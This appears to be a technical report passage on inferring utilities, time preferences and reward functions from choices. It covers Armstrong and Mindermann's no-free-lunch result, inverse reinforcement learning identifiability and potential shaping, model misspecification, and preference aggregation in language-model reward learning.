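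Mistakes are a plausible explanation because both choices can be close. If u(5) is 0.22, the other stream was better both times, but its average utility was higher by only 0.01 and 0.012. In a common model of error, a stream whose average utility is higher by d is chosen with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)), where τ measures the noise. With τ = 0.05, the probability that this person makes both choices is about 20%. For someone with the reversed function, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is about 31%.

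The two choices therefore favour the reversed function by only about three to two. Error is the better explanation unless people who want less pay are nearly as common as people who make small mistakes. Less noise strengthens the evidence for reversal (to about nine to one at τ = 0.01), but a single choice between ten 10s and ten 0s would be far more informative than either of these choices, because the difference in value is so large that a mistake is very unlikely.

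Inferring people's preferences from their choices usually involves assuming that they tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. A planner that always maximises a reward function u behaves exactly like one that always minimises −u. Every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because for each pattern there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function.

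Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough to identify its values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some useless pairs, such as one that gives a person a reward of 1 for whatever they do, are simpler than any realistic account of a human. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and the result holds only for "reasonable" languages.

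They conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which they cannot infer from behaviour alone. Requiring u to be increasing is one such assumption. It is modest when the person has told us that 10 is better than 5, although we then also assume that they meant it.

### Utility, time weights and beliefs

If people choose what they prefer, their choices depend on their utilities, time weights and beliefs together, and a single choice is not enough to tell the three apart.

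Suppose a person gives two periods weights 1 and δ, and u is scaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 1. If they are indifferent between (5, 0) and (0, 10), then u(5) = δ. This doesn't show whether they are patient and find 5 nearly as good as 10, or impatient and find it much worse. Choices between streams of only 10s and 0s help because the values of these streams depend only on the weights. If the person discounts geometrically and prefers (10, 0, 0) to (0, 10, 10), then δ + δ² < 1, so δ and u(5) are both below about 0.62.

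A single saving plan can also fit more than one combination of utility function and discount factor. Suppose someone can earn 10% interest and plans to spend 100 this year and 104 next year. This plan is optimal with u(r) = ln r and a discount factor of about 0.945, or with u(r) = √r and a discount factor of about 0.927. If interest rises to 20%, spending grows by about 13% from one year to the next in the first case and about 24% in the second, so observing the person's plan at the new rate would distinguish the two.

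Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, study a harder version of this problem for automated investment advice. A client decides how much to consume and how much to put into a risky asset, and the adviser wants to learn the client's utilities for consumption and final wealth, along with a discount rate that may vary over time. Earlier work had found that infinitely many utility functions fit a given consumption pattern when nothing is random. Cao, Wu and Xu give conditions under which the adviser can identify both the utilities and the discounting from the client's full plan in a random market.

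Many methods avoid the problem by assuming geometric discounting at a known rate, but behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights fall quickly at first and slowly later, describes people better. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable when agents discount hyperbolically or in other non-geometric ways.

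An observer can also misjudge a person's values by being wrong about their beliefs. Suppose a person chooses a certain 5 over a 10 they would get only if it stays dry. Then u(5) is above the probability they assign to dry weather. An observer who has seen a forecast of 50% may infer that u(5) is above 0.5, but someone who thinks rain is 90% likely would make the same choice with u(5) = 0.2. To isolate the belief, the observer can ask whether the person would rather have 10 if it stays dry or a known 30% chance of 10. Both options offer the same prize, so the choice depends only on how likely the person thinks dry weather is, unless the weather changes what the prize is worth to them.

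*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an inferred reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, if a driver avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed, and the model leaves out that belief, she will appear to dislike bridges.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behavior. The observer sees the agent's policy (a rule that gives an action in each state) and usually knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state. If the reward depends only on the state, the reward function is a per-period utility function with states in place of rewards. Each action also affects which states come later, which makes the inference harder.

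Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in its modern form in 2000. In the version given by Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their main theorem says that a policy π is optimal for rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here γ is the discount factor, and P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of reaching each next state under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected total discounted reward from each starting state. The inequality therefore requires that departing from the policy for one step never increase this total. Each row limits R to one side of a plane, as Choice 1 did for u.

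But these inequalities are weak, so a reward function that gives every state the same number always satisfies them, since it makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh distinguish this problem, and the harmless freedom to shift and rescale R, from the more serious problem that rewards with meaningfully different implications can explain the same policy.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this remaining ambiguity exactly for agents that choose better actions more often but not always. Suppose that an agent can be in room A or room B and, in each period, can stay or move. Its discount factor is 0.5, and in both rooms it stays half the time. One explanation is that it gets no reward for anything. These rewards explain the behaviour equally well:

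| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| In room A | 0 | −1 |
| In room B | 1 | 2 |

With these rewards, being in B is worth 2 more than being in A. In A, moving to B earns 1 less now than staying but brings a future advantage of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the agent is indifferent. In B, staying earns 1 less now than moving but keeps the same future advantage, so the agent is indifferent there too.

In general, pick any number v(s) for each state s. The reward function

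f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

then produces the observed policy, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, λ is the amount of randomness in the agent's choices and s′ is the next state. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers free. The extra terms cannot affect behaviour because they telescope. Their expected discounted total is v of the starting state, whatever the agent does next.

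This freedom is called *potential shaping*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that more data of the same kind do not reduce it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions. In that setting, the agent's behaviour also does not determine the rewards for anything the agent has no chance of doing.

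The ambiguity shrinks if we restrict what the reward may depend on, for example by letting it depend only on which room the agent is in. This rules out the table, which rewards staying and moving differently, and leaves only functions that value the two rooms equally. According to the lecture note, state-only rewards are identified up to a constant exactly when no non-constant v makes v(s) − γE[v(s′)] the same for every action in each state. The condition fails, for example, if the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. Fixing the list of rewards in advance, as this report has done for u, also reduces the ambiguity.

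### Different environments

Watching the agent in new circumstances can also separate the two explanations. If the two-room agent's discount factor rises to 0.9 and λ is 1, an agent with no rewards still stays half the time. For an agent with the rewards in the table, the future advantage of being in B grows from 1 to 1.8, so it chooses B about 69% of the time from either room. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, is enough to determine f up to a constant.

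This depends on what counts as the same reward. If the −1 in the table is assigned to the transition from A to B, and not to the decision to move, then changing how reliably the agent's moves succeed never reveals the difference, because the telescoping terms cancel along whatever path the agent takes. Changing the discount factor can still reveal it.

Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. If the observer can choose any transition probabilities, they can recover the rewards as fully as theory allows with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a more practical algorithm, which first picks environments that constrain the rewards in different ways and then, within them, collects kinds of feedback that take little effort to give. On environments held back for testing,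 it did substantially better than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly.

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) take the payments as known and infer how the agent values them. Their agent maximises the expected value of U(total payment), where U is a utility function for the total, not for each period's payment. The agent's attitude to a gamble can therefore depend on what it has already earned, as in the earlier example of repeated bets.

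Many functions U fit an agent's behaviour in a single environment, and they can imply completely different behaviour in other environments. Lazzati and Metelli prove that U becomes unique if the observer sees all the optimal deterministic policies for every possible set of rewards and transition probabilities (with at least three states, two actions and two periods). Seeing all these policies is like asking the agent about gambles at every probability, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction. If nothing is random, U does not affect behaviour, because every increasing U favours the largest total reward.

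They also asked 15 members of their laboratory what each would do in a five-period problem, given the state, the period and the money earned so far. For 10 of them, the answer depended on the money earned. A sum of per-period utilities can explain that only if the options were tied. But 15 colleagues answering questions about one problem are a small and unusual sample. Models other than U(total) also let past earnings matter.

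Sometimes an agent's choices in the available environments are not enough to determine its rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) infers one player's reward function from its best responses to another player. If the observed responses supply fewer independent equations than there are unknowns, no method can recover the exact reward function. The paper therefore looks for one that leads to approximately the same best responses, which is enough to predict how the player will react.

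### When the model of the agent is wrong

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Suppose a person has δ = 0.6 and u(5) = 0.6, and is indifferent between (5, 0) and (0, 10). An observer who assumes δ = 0.9 will infer that u(5) = 0.9, which fits this indifference exactly. The observer will then value (5, 5, 5) at 2.44 and (10, 10, 0) at 1.9, and recommend the first. But the person prefers the second, because they value the first at 1.18 and the second at 1.6.

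Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far real behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the inferred rewards go wrong. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for three standard models of behaviour: perfectly optimal choice, and two forms of noisy choice in which better actions are more likely. They think it will never be realistic to remove all mismatch between model and behaviour, since that would require a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of psychology.

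In an experimental study cited by Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards and that more accurate models reduce them. Learning the model from the same data is less promising, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer sees the agent in many environments.

Many reward functions can fit the same choices equally well, and how much this matters depends on what the rewards are for. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the work of computer scientists and economists, who have separately studied how to infer rewards from choices. They describe a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A recommender like this can succeed despite the ambiguity, provided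 that new trips resemble old ones. Economists more often want to predict responses to something new, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on cars, and two reward functions that fit past behaviour equally well may give different predictions.

### Choices from more than one person

Suppose one person with u(5) = 0.15 made Choice 1 and another with u(5) = 0.3 made Choice 2. Both have increasing utility functions. But if an observer pools the two choices and tries to explain them with a single utility function, only one that assigns higher utility to worse rewards will fit.

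Companies that train language models face a version of this problem when they collect comparisons of answers from many people and fit one reward function to all of them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers. Two thirds of the pooled judgements favour the first over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. Three equally large groups can produce this cycle even if each person ranks the answers consistently. A single reward function fits these judgements best by giving all three answers the same reward, which predicts an even split for every pair.

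A reward model reduces each answer to a list of features and gives answers with the same features the same reward. Dong and colleagues show that the model's avoidable error is the sum of the information lost when different answers share the same features and the disagreement that no single reward function can fit, such as a cycle. In the example, a feature that fails to distinguish the first answer from the third hides the cycle, because the merged pair then wins half of its comparisons with the second. The total error stays the same, but all of it now comes from missing information.

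More detailed features reduce the first part of the error and can expose more of the second. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The theory gives bounds that move in opposite directions as detail increases, but it does not determine the best level for a given dataset. It shows that a poor fit to pooled judgements is only weak evidence that the individuals lack utility functions.

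### Does everything maximise something?

One objection to this approach is that any behaviour maximises some function, so finding one tells us nothing about the agent. The premise is true if the function can score whole histories, as the first section noted.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an essay with a short proof, replies that the claim has content once we specify what the function may depend on. In its example, an agent moves between states with no randomness, and only the final state has value. Suppose the agent can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is. Staying is optimal from every state only if the function values all final states equally. If rewards at earlier steps were allowed, a reward for staying put would also explain this behaviour.

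Per-period utility functions are restricted in the same way. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 and ten equally weighted periods, the 66 possible distributions can be ranked in more than 10⁹² ways, even without ties. An increasing u can produce only 63 rankings, including those with ties. Ties occur at 31 values of u(5), which divide the range from 0 to 1 into 32 intervals with one ranking each.

For given rewards and time weights, the joint test identifies every finite set of strict preferences that refutes such a function:

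| Strict preferences | Refute every u | Refute every increasing u |
|---|---|---|
| One, between streams with the same distribution | Yes | Yes |
| One, for a dominated stream | No | Yes |
| Several, with equal chosen and rejected mixes for some weights | Yes | Yes |
| Several, with a rejected mix that dominates the chosen mix for some weights | Not by itself | Yes |

The first two rows are special cases of the last two. Choices 1 and 2 belong in the last row, and the common-ratio preferences belong in the third.

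A choice may show only that the chosen stream is at least as good as the other. A constant u then fits any set of choices, so without evidence of strict preference, choices can at most rule out every increasing u. Choices 1 and 2 still do this, because u(5) cannot be both at most 0.2 and at least 0.25. The common-ratio choices do not, since both could be ties.

Second, if the time weights are unknown, the preferences must fail the test for every possible set of weights. A strict violation of separability meets this requirement, but a preference for good rewards late in the stream does not. The experiment with French and lobster dinners looked for such a violation.

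In the discussion below the essay, one reader accepts the theorem but asks why we should expect an agent's values to concern the particular things we have listed. This is a fair challenge to anyone who argues from the theorem that capable agents must maximise some simple quantity. An agent's choices can refute a per-period utility function. This is no reason to think the agent has one, but it does mean that an observer learns something about the agent when many of its choices could have refuted the function and none did.
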